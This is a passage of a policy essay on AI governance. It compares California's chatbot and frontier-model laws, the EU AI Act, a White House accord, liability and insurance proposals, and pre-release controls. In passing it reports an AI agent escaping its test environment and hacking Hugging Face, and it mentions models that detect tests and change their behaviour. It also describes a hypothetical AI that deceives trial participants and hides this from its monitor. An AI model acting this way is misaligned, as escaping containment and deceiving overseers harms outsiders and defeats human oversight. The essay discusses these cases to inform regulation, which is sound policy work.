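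This explanation doesn't extend to misuse, because a model that writes a convincing fake bank letter for a fraudster is doing what its user wants. Competition and weak accountability are more general causes, since they can explain both poor safeguards against fraudsters and badly contained agents.

Harms with the same cause may need different remedies. Researchers with the right records could find the health program's mistake by comparing its scores with how ill patients were, but the equivalent check is less reliable for a model that can recognise a test and change its behaviour. Measures that act on the cause, such as research into making AI behave as intended, can help with both kinds of harm, while measures that act on the damage usually help with only one.

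Red-teaming is the best example that Tokson and colleagues give of an instrument with two purposes. Testers who check a model for toxic text can also learn how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. The same method needs different testers for different risks, because someone who recognises a slur can't necessarily judge whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work. If a law required red-teaming without specifying which risks to test for, a company could comply by testing only for insults.

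### Skills that carry over

California provides some evidence that skill at regulating short-term harms carries over to catastrophic risks. The Assembly's committee on privacy and consumer protection analysed SB 1047 and SB 53, both bills about catastrophe. Its staff compared drafts and explained complicated duties clearly. But they gave no reason for the harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, so skill at drafting seems to have carried over better than expertise about how much risk to accept.

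Auditing could be a stronger case for shared institutions. The July 2025 version of SB 53 required developers to undergo yearly independent audits, but only from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Auditors could have gained some experience in the meantime by checking hiring software and chatbots. The requirement was gone by September, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists its removal among the changes made to satisfy opponents.

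People with the right skills also have to want government jobs. Baum worries that technology companies pay too well for agencies to compete, and hopes a stronger sense of public duty among AI researchers would persuade some to accept a lower salary. That may work for a few fellowships, but a regulator that has to inspect the largest AI companies probably needs a better way to recruit.

### Small harms that add up

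Present harms might also be *risk factors* for a later existential catastrophe. A risk factor isn't itself such a catastrophe but makes one more likely or leaves people less able to respond. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could push them to develop or use worse weapons.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, trace several routes from existing AI to known existential risks:

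- An AI arms race between states could increase the danger of nuclear war and take money and attention away from other threats.
- Recommendation algorithms could spread falsehoods that make people refuse vaccines in a pandemic.
- Surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power permanently.

None of these routes needs AI to become more intelligent than people.

An example with invented numbers shows how a risk factor works. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe pandemic in the next decade and, if it happens, a 1% chance that society never recovers. The chance of permanent collapse is then 0.1%. If AI-generated disinformation destroys so much trust that the chance of never recovering rises to 5%, the chance of permanent collapse rises to 0.5%, even though AI had nothing to do with the virus. Restoring trust would cut that risk by four-fifths, back to 0.1%.

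Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate any such numbers. They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, such as help in designing a response to a pandemic. They make a good case that the routes exist, but their work can't show how much the routes matter or whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops the idea into a full alternative to the usual story of an AI takeover. In the usual story, which Kasirzadeh calls *decisive* risk, one superintelligent system gains control of computers, factories and power supplies, becomes harder to stop with each gain, and causes an abrupt catastrophe. In *accumulative* risk, many ordinary AI systems each damage part of society. The damage spreads and combines, leaving people less able to recover, until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

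Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers use poorly secured household devices as weapons, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't cooperate to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

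The early parts of the scenario resemble harms that already exist, but the trigger, a simultaneous blackout on three continents, does not. Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but a blackout on that scale is a catastrophe in its own right. A legislature that had dealt only with deepfakes and surveillance would have left the power grids exposed.

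It is also unclear whether the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic only partly supports this reply, because it showed that economies can recover from a crisis that spreads everywhere within months.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for simulations and better monitoring, while accepting that researchers still have to work out which warning signs to look for. Until they do, accumulative risk is a good reason to collect more data about present harms, but it gives a legislature little help in deciding which to reduce first.

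The more long-term risk comes from the accumulation of smaller harms, the more the institutions needed for short- and long-term risks overlap. This is the best available support for the claim that institutions for short-term risks would also be enough for long-term ones, but it falls short. Kasirzadeh presents accumulative risk as a second route to catastrophe, alongside a single decisive event, and institutions that prevented the accumulation of harms could still fail to prevent such an event.

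Baum's work suggests a better version of the argument that dealing with near-term harms is sufficient. Today's long-term AI will eventually be near-term AI, so a legislature that always dealt with the next harm would deal with every harm in turn. This works only if a smaller warning comes before each large danger, early enough for people to act on it. The agents that escaped in 2026 were such a warning about loss of control, but a first engineered pandemic might come without one.

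### Two California laws compared

In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) aims to reduce the risk of emotional manipulation, especially in how chatbots respond to users who talk about suicide. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, most of SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as SB 53.

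The two laws are a good test of whether very different harms can share policy instruments, because one legislature wrote both in the same session. The comparison below uses the statutory texts in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 243: companion chatbots | SB 53: frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | anyone who offers a companion chatbot to users in California, whatever their size | developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
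| What they must publish | how they prevent content about suicide and self-harm; a warning that the chatbot may not suit some minors | a report on each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| What they must report | the number of times they referred users to crisis services, and their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts | critical safety incidents; large developers also summarise the catastrophic risks of using their models internally |
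| When | yearly from July 2027 | incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; summaries normally every three months |
| Who sees the reports | the Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data online | the Office of Emergency Services, which releases only an anonymised yearly summary |
| Audits | none | none, but large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators |
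| Whistleblowers | no special protection | protection for employees who work on critical safety risks, and an anonymous channel at large developers |
| Who can sue | anyone injured by a violation | the Attorney General; employees can sue over retaliation |
| Penalties | no state fine; victims can recover their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs | up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

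At a general level, the two laws work the same way. Each requires companies to write down how they deal with a danger, publish some of what they write, and send information to a state office. Both laws define artificial intelligence in the same words. A legislature that knows how to write one of them would clearly find it easier to write the other.

The duties are less alike. SB 243 bars a companion chatbot from talking to users unless its operator has a procedure that meets specific requirements, including referring a user who mentions suicide to a crisis line. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours in long conversations. SB 53 requires large developers to describe and follow their own safety practices but sets no standard for how good those practices must be.

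SB 243, the law on short-term harm, gives companies more direct orders than SB 53, the law on catastrophe. One likely reason is that people already know what a sensible response to a suicidal user looks like, while there is no equally settled way to contain an AI agent that is good at hacking. This supports the view that short-term harms provide the evidence for well-aimed rules, but it also means legislators couldn't have copied SB 243's most useful clauses into SB 53.

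SB 243 can also pose a larger financial threat than SB 53. If a violation of SB 243 injured 1,001 people once each, they could claim at least $1,001,000 in total, while the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. That is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that only just counts as a large frontier developer. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have allowed $10 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

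California uses separate agencies for short- and long-term AI risks. The Office of Suicide Prevention, which handles chatbot harms, is part of the public health department, while the Office of Emergency Services, which handles catastrophic risks, already dealt with wildfires and earthquakes. This suggests that experience managing other disasters may be as relevant to catastrophic AI risk as experience regulating chatbots.

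Separate offices can miss harms that neither one covers. Suppose a companion chatbot began persuading lonely users to reveal the passwords to their employers' computers. The company's yearly report to the Office of Suicide Prevention can contain only crisis referrals and procedures on suicide, so the company couldn't report the problem there. The Office of Emergency Services probably wouldn't hear of it either, unless somebody was hurt or the losses were catastrophic. Kasirzadeh calls this the "risk fragmentation problem". California could reduce it without merging the offices, for instance by giving one team of analysts access to both sets of reports and widening what companies may put in them.

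Legislators have already returned to the chatbot law, as Tokson and colleagues would expect. LegiScan's record of a 2026 bill, *Companion chatbots*, shows that the Senate passed an amendment to SB 243's main duties less than four weeks after they took effect. An Assembly committee approved it by 12 votes to 1 in July. But the amendment still concerned chatbots, and California had written a separate act to deal with catastrophe.

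### The same comparison in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act puts both kinds of rule in one law. Some duties depend on whether people use a system for a "high-risk" purpose, such as hiring or critical infrastructure. Others apply to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The comparison below uses the Act as adopted in 2024, mainly Articles 9 to 15 and 73 for high-risk uses and Article 55 for models.

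| | High-risk uses | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | health, safety and fundamental rights | large-scale risks across the EU |
| Testing | against measures chosen in advance to suit the system's purpose | evaluations of the model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| Serious incidents | report to national authorities, usually within 15 days | report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" |
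| Human oversight | people must be able to supervise the system | no equivalent duty in Article 55 |
| Main supervisor | national authorities | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | the same |

The EU's two sets of duties are more alike than California's. Both require risk assessment, testing, cybersecurity and incident reports, and both carry the same maximum fine. Legislators still gave them to different supervisors, even though they are in the same statute. They had reason to, since a national authority can visit a local employer and examine how it uses hiring software, while 27 separate investigations would be a poor way to examine a model that companies use across the whole EU.

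In 2023, when the Act was still a draft, Sætra and Danaher objected that sorting risks by area of use wasn't enough. They thought extra care made sense for AI that controls a water supply, but that some risks don't belong to any one area. The separate duties for models partly address this objection. An agent that can break into a hospital, a bank or a power company is dangerous because of what it can do, whatever its developer meant it for.

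### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is confusing. An executive order of the same day told the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, as Kumari, in *US AI accord*, explains. The Accord therefore covers today's frontier models as well as any future system that surpasses people. Each company promised four layers of control:

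1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

This is familiar from accounting. Large listed companies have financial controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors, none of which was created to deal with AI risks, let alone catastrophic ones.

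Only the first layer mentions particular dangers. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes them as cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. A company could add the treatment of children to that list and leave the other three layers unchanged. This is probably the best evidence for shared instruments, because most of the structure doesn't depend on which harm it is meant to prevent.

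It is also why the structure guarantees so little. The outside auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do, so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with standards that the company didn't write. Kumari notes that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Even good standards wouldn't be a guarantee. Enron had an outside auditor and an audit committee, and it went bankrupt in 2001 after years of misleading accounts.

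*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The signatories did accept that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. That would make the audits compulsory, but legislators would still have to define what a model must do to pass.

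### Whether the rules work

Similar rules for different risks save effort because legislators can reuse wording, companies can reuse compliance staff, and auditors can move from one subject to another. But a rule that reduces one risk may do nothing about another, and it is very hard to find out whether a rule reduces the risk of a rare catastrophe.

Suppose chatbots contribute to 1,000 crises a year and a new law halves the number. Chance alone would usually move a total of that size by only about 30, so a fall to 500 would be obvious within a year. Now suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an AI catastrophe, and another law halves that to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is:

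- without the law: 0.98^10 ≈ 82%
- with the law: 0.99^10 ≈ 90%

Ten years without a catastrophe are likely with or without the second law, so they would provide almost no evidence of whether it had worked, even if it had prevented far more harm than the first.

Even laws aimed at short-term harms can be hard to evaluate. SB 243 will produce a yearly count of crisis referrals, but a rising count could mean that more users are in distress, that chatbots are better at detecting distress, or only that more people are using them. To learn whether the law saves lives, researchers would need to know what happened to those users afterwards, but the reports to the state exclude any personal information about them.

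Under SB 53, regulators have to learn from events short of catastrophe. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first yearly summary by January 2027, but the reporting rules are so narrow that it could easily be almost empty. That might mean that the models were safe, that companies had failed to report incidents, or that the incidents worth learning from had hurt nobody and so didn't have to be reported.

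## Where the responses differ: irreversible harm, liability and control before release

Besides relying on incident reports, Californians can sue when they are injured. A lawsuit can expose a failure that no regulator heard about and make the company pay for it. But it needs a working court and a defendant with money, and the worst AI harms could leave neither. Liability and learning from incidents both work much better for present harms than for catastrophes. To prevent a catastrophe, lawmakers have to rely more on controlling models before release, which raises problems that a chatbot rule mostly avoids.

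### Lawsuits over chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in early 2024 after becoming deeply attached to chatbots on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that the company lacked proper safeguards. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google, which now employs the founders, settled her case and four others, according to Duffy (2026) in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The terms were not immediately available. A few months earlier, Character.AI had stopped people under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots, though it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits influenced that decision.

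States can sue without waiting for a new AI statute. On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of breaking consumer protection law by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it already has protections for children and wants policies that cover the whole industry. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The states want court orders to change how ChatGPT treats young users, and they also want penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*).

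They have some reason to expect results. In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of social media and promised stronger child-safety measures. It then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, presumably so that they would bear the same costs.

These cases suit courts because the victims are identifiable, the chat records show what the product did, and the defendants can usually pay. But *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, unofficially counts about 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI and argues that any lawyer would now think about how an OpenAI bankruptcy might play out. An OpenAI bankruptcy is speculative, but Character.AI has already gone bankrupt.

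### When the company can't pay

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, a US bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The company had more than $50 million in debt (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). By December it was asking the court to approve two sales worth $44.7 million in total (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). Anyone who wins a new judgment against the company will probably have to compete with its other creditors for the proceeds.

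Disney offered $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology. It had also hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and will reportedly pay them $180 million over three years, according to *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, on the Swedish business site Realtid. None of that money goes to people with claims against Character.AI. Forty-one states complained that the hiring had put off other bidders. The judge let the sale process continue, but did not approve terms that would have shielded Disney and the former employees from legal claims.

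Lawyers and economists call a company *judgment-proof* if it doesn't have the assets to pay for the harm it might cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among the conditions that make companies less careful than they should be. Being judgment-proof can change a company's decisions long before any accident. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could spend $1 billion to remove a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage.

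- Expected saving for society: 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion
- Expected saving for the company: 0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million

Society would gain ten times what the precaution costs, but the company would gain only half of what it costs, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't take it.

Courts could still make companies pay for some harms that the law counts as catastrophic. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold for catastrophe at $1 billion in damage. Meta's settlement was 18 times that amount, so the largest technology companies could pay for a fairly bad cyberattack. But the worst outcomes would bankrupt any company, and there might be no court left to hear the case.

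### Charging for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks courts could deal with this by making companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes adding *punitive damages*, payments beyond the victim's losses, whenever an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from the humans and the weaker AI system monitoring it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. A court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

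- Ordinary damages: 100 × $100,000 = $10 million
- Expected catastrophic harm: 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion
- Punitive damages for each participant: $2 billion ÷ 100 = $20 million

The company pays for the catastrophic risk while the company still exists and a court can still collect the money. Weil would combine this with *strict liability*, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under the usual negligence rule, a developer pays only if it was careless, so it has little reason to go beyond established precautions. That is a serious weakness for AI, because nobody yet knows which precautions would make a very capable system safe.

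The legal obstacles are large. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to let them greatly exceed the victim's losses. In the example, the punitive damages are 200 times those losses. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that the change would affect all of tort law, and that companies might consider it less risky to invest in good lawyers than in safety. Weil accepts that the obstacles are formidable but thinks that state courts or legislatures could remove them.

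A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and have to make it before a system has failed in a way that reveals something about the risk. This is a good reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate more reliable.

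The amount is also right only if every risky deployment leads to a lawsuit. If just one in ten led to a near miss that reached a court, the award would have to be ten times larger, or $20 billion, to have the same effect. An award that large might bankrupt the company, which is the problem the proposal was meant to solve.

Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a developer could train its model never to mistreat trial participants but leave its tendency to deceive unchanged. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this could happen and proposes making the award depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. A jury would then have to estimate much the same quantity as the overlap between short-term and long-term measures, and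 would find it just as hard as a legislature does.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects. Society relies heavily on frontier developers to discover the risks of their own models, but a company that expects to pay for dangers it knew about has a reason not to look for them. Ramakrishnan therefore wants officials or neutral experts to have the power to investigate before any harm occurs.

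### Paying before the harm

Weil would require developers to carry insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, to address companies that can't pay or that underestimate the danger. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it, or its investors to put up enough money instead. Weil calls this a bit of a hybrid, which seems right, because the insurer would decide whether the model was safe enough to release, much as a licensing agency would.

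Trout's 2024 paper instead proposes a government scheme in which developers of models above a compute threshold would pay a fee for each training run, based on how dangerous experts thought the model would be. The government would survey both independent experts and the developers, and pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted, which is meant to reward honesty. Developers would still want to understate their own risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

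If the fee equalled the whole expected loss, the developer in Weil's example would pay $2 billion before training began. No injury or lawsuit would have to come first, which is an advantage over near-miss damages. But the fee would depend on the accuracy of the survey. If the experts were wrong by a factor of ten, as could easily be true of the Delphi panel that estimated AI risks for 2030, the right fee might be $200 million or $20 billion. The scheme could also only discourage developers from taking existential risks, not compensate anyone after a catastrophe, because, as Trout points out, governments would be judgment-proof too.

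In the United States, nuclear plant operators must buy insurance, and the law caps their liability beyond that coverage. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar arrangement for frontier AI and argues that a cap changes less than it seems to, because a company can never pay more than it has. Weil thinks nuclear power is a poor precedent for AI. In his view, the cap does little harm in the nuclear industry because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but AI developers should carry as much of the extreme risk as possible.

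Both would leave some harms uncovered. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a company that publishes information about its model, which helps slower rivals catch up and pushes the leaders to take less care. No court could sensibly make that company pay for an accident at one of the leaders. Courts also struggle to collect from foreign developers with no local assets, and governments that use AI are often immune from lawsuits.

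### Harms that teach nobody anything

Near-miss damages don't work if the first sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, and neither does most learning from incidents. People can learn from a harm only if enough of society survives it and somebody can trace its cause.

The chatbot cases met both conditions, and so did the agent intrusions of summer 2026, though with some delay. That August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about its agent's attack on Hugging Face. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cites a Reuters report that OpenAI failed to notice the hacking for a week. Once investigators knew where to look, they had records to work from.

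An engineered pandemic might leave no such records. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. Even if they could show that someone had made a virus deliberately, they might never learn whether a chatbot had helped. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on a home computer would leave no conversation on any company's servers.

Reports are also too slow to stop a harm that is already happening. A student's opinion article in The Progressive criticizes California for giving companies up to 15 days to report an AI catastrophe, and adds that no public body could do anything about it anyway. (The limit is 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.) The article calls for a law that would let the government shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis began. In June 2026 the federal government showed that it had a power of that kind, under a law meant for exports.

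### Control before release

President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing called for government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and said that this was not a licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which recounts these events, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

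A government could learn a lot in the 30 days if it already had tests ready, but it would run out of time if it had to design them first. The UK's hardest cyber range took months to build, but a model could beat it within a day or two.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, written when the order was still a rumour, Narayanan and Kapoor asked people who want the government to restrict releases where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model, ban open-weight models, or limit where AI researchers may travel. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that without an answer, the demands would grow as models improved. The events of June support them, since an order that disclaimed licensing and a forced withdrawal both came that month.

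Secrecy about the testing framework makes this worse. The Information reported in early November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Companies can't plan around a standard they haven't seen, and voters can't judge whether officials are applying it fairly. In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) suggest tightening export law so that no administration can act arbitrarily against a single company.

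A chatbot rule raises few of these difficulties because regulators can apply it to products already in use. If a companion chatbot fails to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, its operator can correct it for everyone at once. People may already have died because of the failure, but the correction can prevent further deaths, so the state has less need to approve each chatbot in advance.

Anthropic could withdraw its models only because it had never published their weights. If it had, no order could have recalled the copies other people had downloaded. Control before release is therefore most valuable for open-weight models, where the option value of waiting is highest. For hosted models, the power to withdraw them quickly may be enough protection against many harms, but not against those that happen within hours or go unnoticed.

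### Harm before any release

Release controls don't help if a model does its damage while the company is still testing it. OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face during testing, when there was no release for the government to delay. It was running without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. According to the attorneys general's letter, OpenAI never confirmed that the test environment was isolated, and the agent escaped through a software flaw.

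The states responded using existing law. Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says that the coalition told OpenAI to stop all tests of the kind that led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly. Alabama also issued a subpoena under its deceptive trade practices law. That law was designed mainly for businesses that mislead their customers, so it fits badly when a software agent breaks into another company.

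Some of the October suits go further. Besides compensation for harm to children, they ask for limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, as Xinhua reports in *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge in a consumer case would have to decide one of the hardest questions in AI safety. No accepted test shows that a model is aligned, and some models can detect when they are being tested, so the condition could amount to a ban.

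New York's frontier law deals with internal use more directly. From 1 January 2027, large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. Under current guidance, these are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review. If a company started using a dangerous model internally on 2 January, the state might not read about it until the end of April. That delay of nearly four months is long, because the length of cyber tasks that models can handle has been doubling in less than five months.

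An agent with an internet connection can hurt outsiders from the day it starts work, even before its release. Companion chatbots don't really pose this problem, because an unreleased chatbot can't manipulate a child who has no access to it. A legislature can therefore safely wait until the product is on sale.

### What the public should know

Publicity usually helps against consumer harms. Parents who read that a chatbot has encouraged self-harm can take it away from their children, and attackers learn nothing useful from the news. California therefore publishes its data on chatbots' crisis referrals online.

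Discovering a flaw in encryption is different, because anyone who learns of it can use it until others replace the vulnerable software. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public, and had restricted access to the findings.

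Restricting access is sensible while people fix the weaknesses, because publishing an attack method can't be undone. But outsiders then have to trust the companies and the agency about how serious the problem is. Secrecy also may not last. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

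A law can let companies keep information from the public without letting them keep it from everyone. New York's Act lets developers redact parts of what they publish but requires them to keep the full version for five years. Legislators could also set a deadline for an independent review of the redacted parts. A chatbot law has much less need to allow redactions, except to protect the privacy of the people in the conversations.

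### One law or two

Schonander and MacCarthy conclude that Congress should pass two laws. One would deal with frontier models and catastrophic risk, and they would model it on a bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. That draft would require developers to have plans for managing risks before release and would provide $100 million a year for federal testing. The other law would deal with automated decisions that harm consumers. For this they point to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies assess the effects of the AI they use and let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the rules.

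In 1996 Congress shielded websites from most liability for what their users posted, and Schonander and MacCarthy blame that decision for some of the damage that social media later caused. They want Congress to confirm that AI companies have no such exemption. They also think two narrow laws could attract support from both parties if Congress left disputes about energy and jobs to separate bills.

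Maldonado reaches a similar conclusion from how the rules work. Frontier laws apply to how companies build models, while discrimination and privacy laws mostly apply to how people use them. Combining the two could turn the frontier category into a catch-all. Maldonado would keep them as separate layers, with cross-references where necessary.

A single regulatory system would make some failures easier to notice. OpenAI now faces complaints about both its chatbots and its agents, and a regulator that saw all of them could ask whether the same careless testing caused both. Companies would also deal with only one set of officials. But a regulator responsible for everything might spend its time on whatever produced the most complaints and neglect the risk of a catastrophe, which produces no complaints until it happens.

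Two laws are probably better, but the ones that Schonander and MacCarthy propose could leave some harms uncovered. The Hugging Face intrusion did far too little damage to count as a catastrophe, and its victim was a company, not a consumer facing an automated decision. Yet unintended intrusion is one of the best-documented AI harms, and the next one could be much worse. The states had to stretch consumer law to cover intrusion. Maldonado's cross-references would help only if at least one of the two laws already covered it. The simplest fix would be to require frontier developers to report and contain any unauthorised access by their agents, whatever the damage.

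### Severity and reversibility matter more than time

Someone who rejects the split between short-term and long-term risks could accept all of this and reply that the responses differ because some harms are too big to pay for or impossible to undo, not because of when they happen. A few examples suggest that this is largely right.

| Harm | When | Could the developer pay? | Could anyone undo it? | Most useful response |
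|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software wrongly rejects a loan application | now | yes | mostly | liability |
| A chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm | now | yes, but money can't make up for a death | not a death | safety rules for the product, then liability |
| An agent wipes a hospital's records | soon | usually | if there are backups | containment rules, then liability |
| A published model helps somebody start a pandemic | perhaps soon | no | no | control before release |
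| Household robots scratch floors | in twenty years | yes | yes | liability |

Ordinary liability would work well for the robots, the most distant case, but would be nearly useless for the pandemic, which could come much sooner. A legislature that used liability for near harms and control before release for distant ones would therefore apply the wrong kind of law to both.

A teenager's death is irreversible, but few people would require a government licence for every chatbot, so irreversibility alone isn't enough to justify control before release. A pandemic is different because so many people could die before anyone had a chance to correct the mistake.

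Timing also affects how much legislators can know when they write a rule. They can wait to write one on household robots until the robots are on sale and people have complained about them. But a rule on publishing dangerous model weights has to be in force before anyone publishes them, so legislators will often have to pass it on weaker evidence.

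## Whether attention to catastrophe displaces attention to present harms

Legislators who spend a session on dangerous model weights have less time for chatbots or hiring software. Since the dispute of 2023, critics have gone further and argued that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the people AI already hurts. This *displacement claim* makes two predictions that evidence could contradict:

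- opinion: people who hear about catastrophe become less worried about present harms;
- law: attention to catastrophe leads legislatures to pass fewer or weaker laws against present harms.

One claim could be true without the other. Both are causal, so a weak law on hiring software is evidence of displacement only if legislators would have passed a stronger one had they heard less about catastrophe.

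### Experiments on public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the prediction about opinion on 10,800 people, 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

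Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows by how many points the existential headlines raised or lowered each rating. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people, US) | May 2024 (3,000, US and UK) | June 2024 (4,800, US) |
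|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| The same, 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| The same, 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

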